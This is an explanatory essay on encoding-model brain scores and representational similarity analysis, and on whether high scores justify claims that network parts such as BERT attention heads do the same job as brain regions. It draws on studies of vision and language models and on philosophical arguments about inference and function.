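# Brain-prediction and representational-similarity scores as tests of functional analogy between network components and cognitive faculties

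## The two kinds of score and the claim they are used to support

Brain-prediction scores and representational-similarity scores measure how closely activity in an artificial neural network corresponds to activity in a brain. Researchers obtain them by giving the same sentences, images or films to a person and to a network, then comparing the two sets of responses. A brain-prediction score measures how accurately the network's internal activity predicts the brain recording. A representational-similarity score measures whether stimuli that evoke similar responses in the network also evoke similar responses in the brain. Neuroscientists developed both methods to study brains, but many researchers now also take a high score for a network, or for one part of it, as evidence that the network or part does the same job as some brain region or mental faculty.

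In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (2024), Kumar, Sumers and colleagues used the outputs of the 144 attention heads in BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict brain scans of 63 people listening to stories. An attention head is a small part of a network that carries information from some words to others. The heads differed in which brain regions their outputs predicted well. If one head's output predicts activity in the angular gyrus, a region of the parietal lobe that is active when people follow a story, does that head do what the angular gyrus does?

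### What a functional analogy requires

Two parts of different systems are functionally analogous when they play the same role, which requires that both respond to the same things, both do the same thing with that information, and the rest of each system uses the result in the same way. The pupil of the eye and the automatic aperture of a camera come close to meeting all three conditions. Both respond to brightness and narrow an opening as it rises, which keeps the light within the range that the retina or the sensor can handle. A handheld light meter also responds to brightness, and anyone could predict the width of a person's pupil rather well from its readings. But the meter meets only the first condition, because it doesn't control how much light passes through an opening and nothing behind it forms an image.

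The first two conditions are fairly easy to spell out for some of BERT's heads. One head links verbs to their direct objects. In the phrase "hatch the secret plan", it responds to the relation between "hatch" and "plan", and it adds information about "hatch" to the network's representation of "plan". It is harder to establish how the later layers use this information, though it presumably helps them guess missing words, which was BERT's training task. A brain region analogous to this head would have to respond to verbs and their objects, combine them in a comparable way, and send the result to regions that use it for a comparable purpose.

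A shared name is not evidence that a network component and a cognitive faculty play the same role. In psychology, "attention" means selecting some of what a person perceives or thinks about at the expense of the rest, while in a network it means a particular weighted average. *Making sense of transformer success* points out that nothing specific in the mechanisms of transformer language models was designed with the brain's language processing in mind. Cognitive vocabulary has spread anyway. *Attention heads of large language models*, a survey, classifies heads by a four-stage framework modelled on human cognition. Such labels may turn out to be apt, but that depends on the roles the components play.

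### Layers, attention heads and brain recordings

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, each of which combines its input numbers using adjustable weights and outputs one number, its activation. The units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task well. A language model keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the version of BERT that Kumar and colleagues used, the vector has 768 numbers, and each of the 12 layers revises it.

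BERT and the GPT models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Kumar and colleagues singled out the heads because only they move information between tokens, so anything the context contributes to a word's vector comes through them.

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the head compares the query of *i* with the key of every token *j* in the passage by taking their dot product (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products). It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These are the attention weights *a*ᵢⱼ, and the output of the head for token *i* is the weighted average of the value vectors **v**ⱼ:

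**z**ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ **v**ⱼ

If the weight from "plan" to "hatch" is large, the output for "plan" consists mostly of the value vector of "hatch". In BERT this output has 64 numbers per token, and Kumar and colleagues compared these numbers with brain activity.

The most common method of recording brain activity in this literature is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres across that each contain a great many neurons. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels. The scanner takes one image every 1.5 to 2 seconds, while a language model processes three or four tokens for each second of speech, so a single image covers several words.

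Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. It follows changes within milliseconds, but the skull blurs the signal, and each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from wide areas of cortex. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain and is precise in time and place. However, it is available only in patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons, usually people with epilepsy, and it covers only the areas the surgeons chose. None of these methods isolates single neurons. Studies of vision often use monkeys instead, with electrodes inside the cortex that record the firing of individual cells or small groups of them.

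### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression, usually linear, that predicts brain activity from a network's activations for the same stimuli. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), 22 of 25 recent studies comparing language models with brains relied on encoding models. Most authors call the prediction's accuracy a "brain score".

Researchers first match the network's activations to the brain images. A person listens to a story in the scanner, the network receives the transcript, and the researchers store the activations of the component under study. They then pool the activations of all tokens that fall within one brain image, for instance by averaging. Because the blood signal lags behind neural activity, they also add delayed copies of the activations. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a tutorial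 on the method, uses delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds in an example. The regression can then be used to estimate which delay suits each voxel.

Next comes the fit. Let **y** be the recording from one voxel over time, and **X** a table with one row per time point and one column per activation. The model predicts **y** as a weighted sum of the columns, and fitting it means finding the weights **w**. The columns are often very numerous. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes a model of responses to film clips with roughly 78,000 of them. With that many, ordinary regression would reproduce the noise in the recording almost perfectly and predict nothing new. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It finds the **w** that minimises

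‖**y** − **Xw**‖² + α‖**w**‖²

and the solution has a closed form:

**ŵ** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + α**I**)⁻¹ **X**ᵀ**y**

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second term grows with the size of the weights, and α scales it. At α = 0 the method is ordinary regression, and as α rises the weights shrink towards zero. Researchers choose α by trying several values on parts of the training data. Kumar and colleagues used a variant called banded ridge regression, which gives each group of columns its own α.

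Researchers fit the weights in **w** to the brain data, separately for each voxel. The predicted recording therefore depends on both the network's activations and this fitted readout.

The researchers then apply the fitted weights to stimuli that were not used in the fitting and compare the prediction with the actual recording. Kumar and colleagues divided each story into three parts, fitted on two and tested on the third, in rotation. Some studies report the correlation *r* between predicted and recorded activity, and others report *R*², the share of the recording's variance that the prediction accounts for. The same prediction gets a different number on each measure, so a well-scaled prediction with an *r* of 0.3 has an *R*² of 0.09.

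A correlation of 0.3 sounds poor, but brain recordings are noisy, and no model could predict the noise. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that any model could reach given that noise. To find it, researchers present the same stimulus several times and see how far the responses agree. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) gives the highest attainable correlation as

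*r*ₘₐₓ = 1 / √(1 + (1/*N*) × (noise power / signal power))

where *N* is the number of repetitions over which the researchers average. If the noise in a voxel has three times the power of the signal and the person hears the story once, the ceiling is 1/√4 = 0.5. The normalised score is the raw correlation divided by the ceiling, so a study that finds a correlation of 0.3 reports 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the person hears the same story ten times and the researchers average the responses, the ceiling goes up to 0.88. The raw correlation of the same model should go up too, to about 0.53, and the normalised score stays at 0.6. That is the point of the division: it separates the quality of the model from the quality of the recording.

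Published figures are hard to compare, partly because some studies square the ratio and some do not. The installation example for Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, shows a raw value of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076, which is (0.225 / 0.816)². Squared this way, the score of the model with a correlation of 0.3 under a ceiling of 0.5 is 0.36. *TRIBE* (2025), which describes a system that predicts brain responses to films, reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and equates it with 54% of the explainable variance. The share is closer to 30%, because variance explained is the square of the correlation.

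The ceilings are also estimated differently. Kumar and colleagues based theirs on the agreement between listeners who each heard the story once. This method treats any response specific to one person's brain as noise. A model with weights fitted to that person can therefore exceed the ceiling, whereas it should exceed one based on repeated presentations only through estimation error.

### Representational similarity analysis

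Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without predicting one from the other. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea in spatial terms. A brain region's response to a stimulus is a list of numbers, one per voxel or electrode, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A set of stimuli gives a set of points, and the region's representational geometry is their arrangement, as summarised by the distances between them. A layer or an attention head has a representational geometry in the same sense.

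For each system separately, the researcher computes how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ. A common measure is one minus the correlation between the two lists of response values; another is the straight-line distance between them. These differences go into a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with a row and a column for each stimulus. The researcher makes one table for the brain region and one for the network component, then correlates their entries to get the RSA score. If there are several networks, a last step tests whether their scores differ by more than chance.

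Suppose a network component and a brain region each respond to three sentences, one about a dog, one about a puppy and one about interest rates, and their responses differ as follows.

| Pair of sentences | Dissimilarity in the network | Dissimilarity in the brain region | Rank in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and puppy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Dog and interest rates | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Puppy and interest rates | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 |

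The order of the pairs is the same in both systems, so the rank correlation is 1, the highest possible value. (The ordinary correlation, which takes the sizes of the dissimilarities into account, is 0.98.) The rank correlation is 1 even though the dissimilarities run from 0.1 to 0.9 in one system and only from 0.3 to 0.6 in the other, and even if the component has 64 units and the region 500 voxels, with no unit corresponding to any voxel. With only three pairs, a random ordering has a one in six chance of producing a perfect rank correlation. Real studies have far more pairs, with 102 stimuli yielding 5,151.

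Schütt and colleagues require any measure that compares two RDMs to ignore scale, because dissimilarities in a network and in a brain usually have no common unit of measurement. Because the distance matrix contains only distances, it also, in their words, "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons". This makes it possible to compare a monkey with a person, or a person with a network, but it also means that two populations can have identical RDMs while their individual cells or network units respond to quite different things.

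RSA also has a noise ceiling, with an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is the highest average agreement that any single RDM can reach with all the participants' RDMs, so no model can score higher on the same data. When agreement is measured by ordinary correlation, the RDM that reaches this bound is the average of the participants' normalised RDMs. Researchers estimate the lower bound by computing the best RDM from some participants and testing it on the others.

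Basic RSA differs from an encoding model mainly in that it fits no weights. An encoding model's regression can give most activations a weight near zero and rely on the few that improve its predictions. Basic RSA counts every unit, so a few units with large, irrelevant variation can dominate the RDM and hide a resemblance that the regression would find. However, Schütt and colleagues note that RSA usually needs fitted weights on a deep network's features to match the brain well, and they extend the method to allow for such fitting.

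### The analyst's choices and brain benchmarks

Both methods leave several choices to the researcher, including which part of the network to score. BERT has 12 layers and 144 heads, and the highest of 144 noisy scores will tend to be too high by luck alone. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a study of vision models, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) deal with this by choosing the best layer on one set of film clips and reporting its score on another. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) averages over all 12 layers instead of selecting one. This average will usually be lower than the best layer's score, and it describes the layers as a whole rather than the best one.

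Researchers also choose the brain region, and whether to average over all its voxels or only those with a reliable signal. For fMRI, they also choose how to pool the tokens that fall within each brain image and how many delays to allow. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compares the designs of four influential language studies, which used zero, four, six and eight delays. In the paper's own tests, using only the last token in each image gave consistently lower scores than pooling all of them. Assigning time points to the training and test sets at random gave substantially higher scores than keeping stretches of time together, because neighbouring moments in a story resemble each other.

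Encoding accuracy and RSA are the best-known metrics, but there are many others. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities between stimuli, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes it as essentially identical to RSA. Other metrics differ widely. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared networks with recordings from monkeys and found that the measures disagreed about which networks were closer to the data. It describes choosing a measure as "making a commitment to what we care about in the two systems".

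A brain benchmark fixes most of these choices in advance so that any two networks receive comparable scores. It consists of brain data, a procedure for running the same experiment on a network, and a metric. Brain-Score is the best-known collection of brain benchmarks. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, and according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* it now covers vision and language across dozens of datasets. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) sets out its rules for vision. A network must take images as input, be able to attempt the tasks that the human or animal subjects performed, and come with a stated mapping between its layers and brain areas. The platform then scores the network on every benchmark and averages the results.

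Brain-Score still depends on these choices, but its designers made them once for all users. They weighted all benchmarks equally because any other weighting seemed arbitrary to them, but equal weighting also affects how models rank. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) re-ranked the vision models by their average rank across metrics instead of their average score, and the new order correlated with the old one at only 0.47.

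A public ranking also gives people a reason to tune their networks to it. Schrimpf and colleagues proposed limiting how often anyone can see test scores and continuing to add new benchmarks. They add that if a network fits enough benchmarks and also does well on the newest ones, it might have "overfit" the entire domain, at which point "we can declare success".

### From score to claim

That remark makes sense only if finding a sufficiently broad match amounts to finding the brain's mechanism, or something near it. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) state this assumption outright in *Brain-Score*, writing that the networks functionally most similar to the brain "will contain mechanisms that are most like those used by ...".

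Kumar and colleagues make a more specific claim about attention heads. For each of 144 heads, they measured how well a given grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object, can be decoded from the head's output, and how well the same output predicts activity in a given brain region. They use the term "shared functional specialization" when the heads that do well on the relation also tend to do well on the region, and they describe this result as linking the region to "the computation of that dependency". Both measurements concern information that a fitted model can read out of a head, and neither measures what the region does with that information or what other regions do with the result.

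Dupré la Tour and colleagues draw a much weaker conclusion from the same sort of evidence. They write that if an encoding model predicts activity in some part of the brain, some of the information in the model's features is also present in that activity. This bears on the first condition for a functional analogy, that both parts respond to the same things, but not on the other two.

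## What follows logically from a high score

Popular accounts often claim much more than that models and brains share information. In January 2026 the science journalist Mordechai Rorvig reported in Foom, an AI safety magazine, on a study of how well language models predict activity in the brain's language network, the regions that process language. Rorvig wrote that AI programs can strongly resemble large brain regions, "performing similar functions, and doing so using highly similar signal patterns". On this reading, commercial AI is "profoundly brain-like", which confirms both its abilities and the risks it might pose. The study's first author, Badr AlKhamissi, told the magazine that the models' similarity to the brain is probably growing as they improve, but added that "we're not 100% sure about it."

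Rorvig's sentence makes one claim about signals and another about functions. The correlations bear directly on the signals, but "highly similar" is a generous description of them. A regression with many fitted weights usually relates the two sets of signals, so they need not look alike to produce a high score. A language model and a person can both finish a sentence, and we can establish that without brain scans. The scans are relevant to the claim that some part of the network does the job of some part of the brain, but a high score supports that claim only with a further argument connecting the two.

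### The argument and its flaw

For an attention head and the angular gyrus, the argument goes like this:

1. If the head played the same role as the angular gyrus, its output would predict activity there.
2. The head's output predicts activity there.
3. Therefore the head plays the same role as the angular gyrus.

The first premise, that a head sharing a brain region's role will score well, is plausible but not certain. A head could share the role and still score badly because the scanner blurs the relevant activity or because the region holds its result in a form that a linear regression can't detect. The second premise, that the head scores well, is the measurement. The conclusion that the head shares the role can be false even if both premises are true, so the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, a handheld light meter's readings predict the pupil's width,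 but the meter doesn't play the pupil's role.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found this pattern in cognitive computational neuroscience. In their reconstruction, researchers write as if they believed that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do. That premise would make the argument valid, but it is false, and Guest and Martin think nobody explicitly believes it about a system as complex as the brain. Researchers can defend the converse, that if a model does what humans do, then it will correlate with human behaviour or brain data, but the argument is invalid with that premise.

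They cite researchers' responses to failures as evidence that nobody holds the stronger premise, that correlation guarantees that a network does what humans do. Changes to a photograph's pixels that are too slight for people to notice can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. If the stronger premise were true, a network that makes such mistakes could not have correlated with human data in the first place. Researchers instead accept the correlation and try to change the network or its training.

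Guest and Martin also compare two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time, but nobody could learn about the gears of one by studying the circuits of the other. The example applies to brain scores even though they compare internal activity and not just outputs. Both mechanisms keep track of the time, so a suitable fitted readout would predict the positions of the gears from the numbers stored in the chip.

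### A score as evidence

The best reply is that scientists argue in this form all the time and are often right. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier reasoned that an unseen planet would pull Uranus off its predicted path. Uranus was off its path, so he inferred a planet, and astronomers found Neptune near where he had calculated. Taken as a deduction, this too affirms the consequent. Philosophers call it inference to the best explanation, or abduction, and it depends on having considered the right rival explanations. Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury and inferred a planet that doesn't exist, because nobody had yet thought of the true explanation, general relativity.

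Guest and Martin accept that abduction has the same logical form as the fallacy, but they object that it needs a selection of good explanations to choose from, which the field may not yet have. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, are more hopeful. They regard neural networks as a language for expressing many computational hypotheses, each of which makes testable predictions for any input. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, likewise defend the work as a long-term programme whose value does not depend on any single network. On this view, a high score is one piece of evidence among many, and the main question is how much it should change anyone's mind.

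Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a head shares a region's role. The remaining 80% goes to a rival hypothesis, that the two share only input information: both respond to the same features of the text but do different things with them. Bayes' theorem gives the researcher's belief after a high score:

P(role | high score) = P(role) × P(high score | role) / [P(role) × P(high score | role) + P(input only) × P(high score | input only)]

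This example assumes, for illustration, a prior probability of 0.2 that the role is shared. If a high score has a probability of 0.9 when the role is shared and 0.8 when only input information is shared, a high score raises the probability of a shared role to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. If the 0.8 is instead 0.1, a high score raises the probability of a shared role to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

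| Illustrative test | P(high score) if role shared | P(high score) if only input information shared | Belief after a high score | Belief after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hypotheses predict a high score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| Only a shared role predicts a high score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |

On the weaker test, the researcher would learn more from a low score than from a high one, since a low score would cut the belief from 20% to 11%. It would take 19 independent high scores on the weaker test to match one high score on the stronger test, and scores from different datasets are hardly independent. If shared input information produced the first high score, it will probably produce the next as well.

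A starting point of 20% is also high for one particular head and region, given how many pairs there are. Starting from 1%, even the stronger test raises the probability only to about 8%. The calculation also includes only two hypotheses. Any other explanation of a high score, such as a flaw in how the researchers split their data, would take some of the probability too.

One case suggests that 0.8 may be a fair guess for the rival hypothesis. Language models that learned only from text can predict activity in the auditory cortex while people listen to speech. When researchers disrupted a model's information about word length, it could no longer predict that activity, according to their article in The Transmitter. Longer words generally take longer to say, so the model could predict a response to sound without doing anything like hearing.

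The choice of network also seems to affect scores less than it would if scores tracked roles. Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024) write in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* that it is on "shaky ground" to infer that a network predicts a brain area because the area shares the network's training objective, since networks trained for different objectives can arrive at similar representations. Jain and colleagues, who build encoding models themselves, add that researchers know the networks predict brain responses extremely well but are unsure why. One possible explanation is that networks learn features of language that are useful for many purposes, which would produce high scores without any shared role.

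### Second-order isomorphism

The idea of comparing two systems by their patterns of similarity is older than current networks. Psychologists first used it to explain how a mental representation could resemble the thing it represents, since whatever happens in the brain when a person thinks of a square presumably isn't square. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed comparing the relations among representations with the relations among the things represented. The representation of a square should be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of an unrelated thing, such as a taste. They called this correspondence between two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism, as distinct from a first-order isomorphism, which would be a match between each object and its own representation.

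Shepard and Chipman asked people to judge how similar 15 American states are in shape, sometimes from outlines and sometimes from the names alone. The two sets of judgements agreed closely, which suggested that people who saw only the names were using something that preserved the relations among the shapes. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) applies this idea to neural activity. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe it as a search for a second-order isomorphism in activation patterns in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

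Philosophers took up the idea in a dispute about meaning. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept is a position in a state space, with one dimension for the activity of each neuron or unit. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore doubted that this could explain how two people, or two networks, can have the same concept. The two spaces have different dimensions, so it is unclear what being at the same position in both would mean.

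In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and a longer paper in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell proposed comparing the distances between representations instead of their positions. They trained networks to sort colours into categories, using different numerical formats for the colours and different numbers of hidden units, the units between input and output. For each network, they measured the distances between the hidden states that different colours produced, then correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were high, even between networks whose state spaces had different numbers of dimensions.

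This doesn't fully settle the question of content, because representations with different contents can have matching distances, much as a map of one town might happen to fit another. The experiment also started with networks whose hidden units had similar roles, since all the networks had learned the same task and in each the hidden units fed an output that named the colour. Laakso and Cottrell found that a shared role can produce a shared geometry. That supports the conditional at the start of the fallacious argument, but not the reverse inference from shared geometry to shared role. Later mathematical proofs make this gap precise.

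### Why the same content can have different roles

Even if the distances showed that the content is the same, the roles could still differ, as they do for the light meter and the pupil, which both register brightness.

The philosopher Robert Cummins's account of function in *Functional Analysis* (1975) explains the difference. He defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. To identify the function, we break that capacity down into simpler abilities of the parts and show how the parts, given their organisation, produce it. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries oxygen and nutrients around the body. The heart also makes a noise, but this is not its function in the circulatory system because it doesn't help explain circulation.

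On this account, nobody can identify a part's function by studying that part in isolation. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, say that we can learn about as much about human language from language models as we can about how birds fly from aeroplanes. The comparison is more interesting when applied to parts than to whole systems. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, whereas an aeroplane's wings provide lift and its engines provide thrust. Whether the two kinds of wing are functionally analogous depends on which capacity one is analysing and on what the other parts do.

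A high score for BERT's verb-object head also would not show what the brain uses the information for. Like the head, a brain region might carry exactly the information that "plan" is the object of "hatch". BERT may use that information only to guess missing words, whereas the brain might use it to work out who is plotting what, or to prepare a reply.

A component can carry information that the rest of its system doesn't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore distinguish information that a researcher can decode from a component, information that later stages use, and the operation the component performs with it. They cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. They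 also cite language models that encode grammatical properties their training task didn't require. An encoding model's regression can likewise draw on information that no later layer uses.

### What a dissimilarity matrix stands for

The word "representational" in "representational dissimilarity matrix" comes from mathematics, where a space can represent any data at all. The entries in a matrix computed from brain data may therefore not concern representations in the psychologist's sense, a question the philosopher Adina Roskies examined in 2021.

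Roskies distinguishes the content of a representation from its vehicle, the physical state that carries the content and has effects in the brain. Voxels cannot be vehicles, because the scanner's grid creates them and the brain does nothing with them. The vehicles are presumably populations of neurons somewhere inside the voxels, so a pattern across voxels is a stand-in that helps researchers decide where to look. An RDM can still provide information about content, to the extent that the brain arranges its states so that similar things produce similar activity. But it doesn't show whether any later process uses that arrangement. Roskies therefore calls what RSA finds "provisional representations".

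Roskies points out that psychologists have long accepted mental representations on thinner evidence than RSA provides. In 1971 Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of solid objects and asked whether the two objects were the same shape. People took longer to answer the further one object had to turn to line up with the other, and psychologists inferred that people rotate a mental image. Reaction times give no access to any vehicle, or even indicate where in the brain to look for one. But they have a direct connection to behaviour, which many RSA studies lack.

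Some RSA studies have that connection too. Roskies describes an experiment by Ian Charest and colleagues (2014) on the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The geometry of responses to familiar objects varied between people, and this variation predicted differences in how similar they judged the objects to be. That makes it more likely that the geometry matters to the person, though the evidence is correlational.

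When one RDM comes from a brain and the other from a network, researchers know more about the network. They have every activation, so they know the network's vehicles exactly, and they can change an activation to see what depends on it. For the brain, they usually have only a measured pattern that stands in for the vehicles. When the RSA score is high, they have therefore matched a network state whose use they can discover to a brain pattern whose use is still unknown.

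### When an abstract model captures a mechanism

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) makes the most developed case for drawing stronger conclusions from the scores. It starts from a requirement that David Kaplan and Carl Craver set out in 2011. A model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to parts, activities and organisational features of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, and if the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. Artificial networks seem to fall far short of this requirement, since their units don't spike and they learn by methods that most neuroscientists consider biologically implausible.

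Cao and Yamins reply that every model leaves things out, and that experimenters do the same when they record firing rates and ignore molecules. They propose two conditions for leaving out the right things. One is that the model must be runnable, meaning that it takes new inputs of the kind the real system receives and produces the behaviour. A model that can do this has kept enough detail to produce the behaviour. A diagram with one box per brain area fails this condition because nobody can feed it a photograph and get an answer.

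The other condition concerns how one matches the model to a brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so neuroscientists already need a rule for translating between individuals. For higher visual areas they often assume that the response of neuron *i* in one animal to a stimulus *x* is a weighted sum of the responses of the neurons *j* in the same area of another animal:

*t*ᵢ(*x*) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*x*)

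Cao and Yamins require the mapping from model to animal to be of the same type as the mapping from animal to animal. This gives the linear regression in an encoding model a justification beyond convenience. The requirement is also somewhat strict, because successive visual areas transform their input nonlinearly, so a linear map should not be able to turn one area into another. They acknowledge that nobody has yet recorded enough neurons to know whether linear maps are the right type. If animals turn out to be more alike than linear maps imply, linear regression is too lenient a test of models.

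Several accurate predictors fail these conditions. Cao and Yamins describe a seven-layer network that reproduces the input-output behavior of a single cortical neuron very well. They don't count it as a model of the cell's mechanism because its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell. They say the same of networks that predict how proteins fold.

Cao and Yamins think that certain vision networks pass, at least approximately. These networks learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, without any brain data. Their early layers best match early visual areas, their middle layers best match an intermediate area called V4, and their late layers best match the inferior temporal cortex. The networks account for about 50% of the variance in neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex. They also predict these responses better than a model that is told each object's category, so the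 score reflects more than correct categorization. Cao and Yamins put the figure at about 87% relative to how well one animal predicts another, although the correlations they report (0.7 for the network, 0.8 between animals) imply a little under 80% when squared. They grant that the shortfall matters and that better models may need feedback connections. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, rejects the conclusion for networks whose support comes from RSA, because different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms.

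Even if Cao and Yamins are right about vision, their argument doesn't apply to a single component with a high score. It depends on a whole network performing the task, with its sequence of layers matching a sequence of brain areas. A score for one attention head gives only one correspondence. Their conditions would also require the parts of BERT that provide the head's input and use its output to map onto the brain areas that do the same for the angular gyrus.

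## Studies that predict brain activity from networks

A high score from one network is weak evidence of functional analogy, and a trend across many networks is stronger. If networks that perform a task better also predict brain activity better, although nobody used brain data to build them, then performing the task seems to push a network towards something the brain also has. The best-known results in this field are trends of this kind.

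### Object recognition and the visual cortex of monkeys

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex and 128 sites in V4, the area that provides most of the inferior temporal cortex's input.

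The researchers then generated thousands of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They chose the settings of 2,016 networks at random, selected another 2,043 for how well they sorted the objects into eight categories, and selected a further 1,876 for how well they predicted the recordings from the inferior temporal cortex. In all three groups, networks that sorted better also tended to predict the recordings better. The correlation was 0.55 in the random group and 0.78 in the group selected for sorting. The networks that sorted best predicted the recordings as well as the networks selected for predicting them.

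Yamins and colleagues next built a larger network with four layers, choosing its settings on a separate set of images with different objects. A linear readout of its top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer accounted for 51.7% in V4. The V4 result is more informative because the researchers had selected the network only for its top-layer output. An object's category is almost no help in predicting V4 responses, so the match there can't be a by-product of categorizing objects correctly. The network's predictions also reproduced the RDM of the inferior temporal cortex almost up to the noise ceiling. However, Yamins and colleagues calculated the network's RDM from these fitted predictions rather than the raw activations, so the regression contributed to the match.

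Yamins and colleagues concluded that pressure to recognise objects, through evolution or development, shaped both areas. The evidence supports this only for networks built somewhat like the visual system, with stacked layers and filters repeated across the image. A hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of the categories but without this architecture fell well below the trend, and they say that neither good categorisation nor the architecture is enough on its own.

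Later networks fit the recordings better. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data* (2023) reports noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for the inferior temporal cortex. Squaring these gives 90% and 77% of the variance explained.

### Language models and next-word prediction

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) applied the same strategy to language. They tested how well 43 networks predicted three sets of recordings from the brain's language network. The networks ranged from simple lists with one fixed vector per word to large transformers. GPT2-xl, a transformer trained to predict the next word, scored highest overall. Their brain score is approximately the raw correlation divided by the noise ceiling.

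| Recordings | People | Noise ceiling | Score of GPT2-xl | Implied raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI while reading short passages | 10 | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 0.32 |
| Electrodes on the cortex (ECoG) while reading sentences | 5 | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 0.17 |
| fMRI while listening to stories | 5 | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 |

According to the paper's abstract, the best networks predict nearly 100% of explainable variance. This holds for the first two datasets, but in the third, the score of 32% has to be squared, which gives only about 10%.

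The ceilings are also low. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated them from how well other people's recordings predict one person's, so a network that scores 100% predicts a person's recordings about as well as other people's recordings do. Because those predictions are weak, even a score of 100% leaves much of the recorded activity unpredicted. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from the inferior temporal cortex.

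Schrimpf and colleagues' main argument again rested on a trend, in which networks that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Brain scores showed no such relationship with performance on a standard set of other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. Networks with higher brain scores also tended to be better at predicting how long people take to read each word (r = 0.65). Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain".

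This is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation of 0.44, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation between networks unexplained. Nancy Kanwisher, a co-author, was more careful in the McGovern Institute's *Artificial intelligence sheds light on how the brain processes language* (2021), where she said that the fit "very indirectly suggests" something about what the brain is doing. Networks with random weights also scored well above chance, which the team took as a sign that architecture contributes to the score. However, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, a 2026 re-analysis of the same three datasets, argues that such alignment can arise from overlooked confounds.

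Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, analysed the responses of 102 people to 400 isolated sentences, using both fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of neural activity millisecond by millisecond. Networks that were better at predicting words from context again resembled the brain more. The middle layers of the networks predicted brain activity best. The last layers did worse, although they are closest to the network's next-word prediction.

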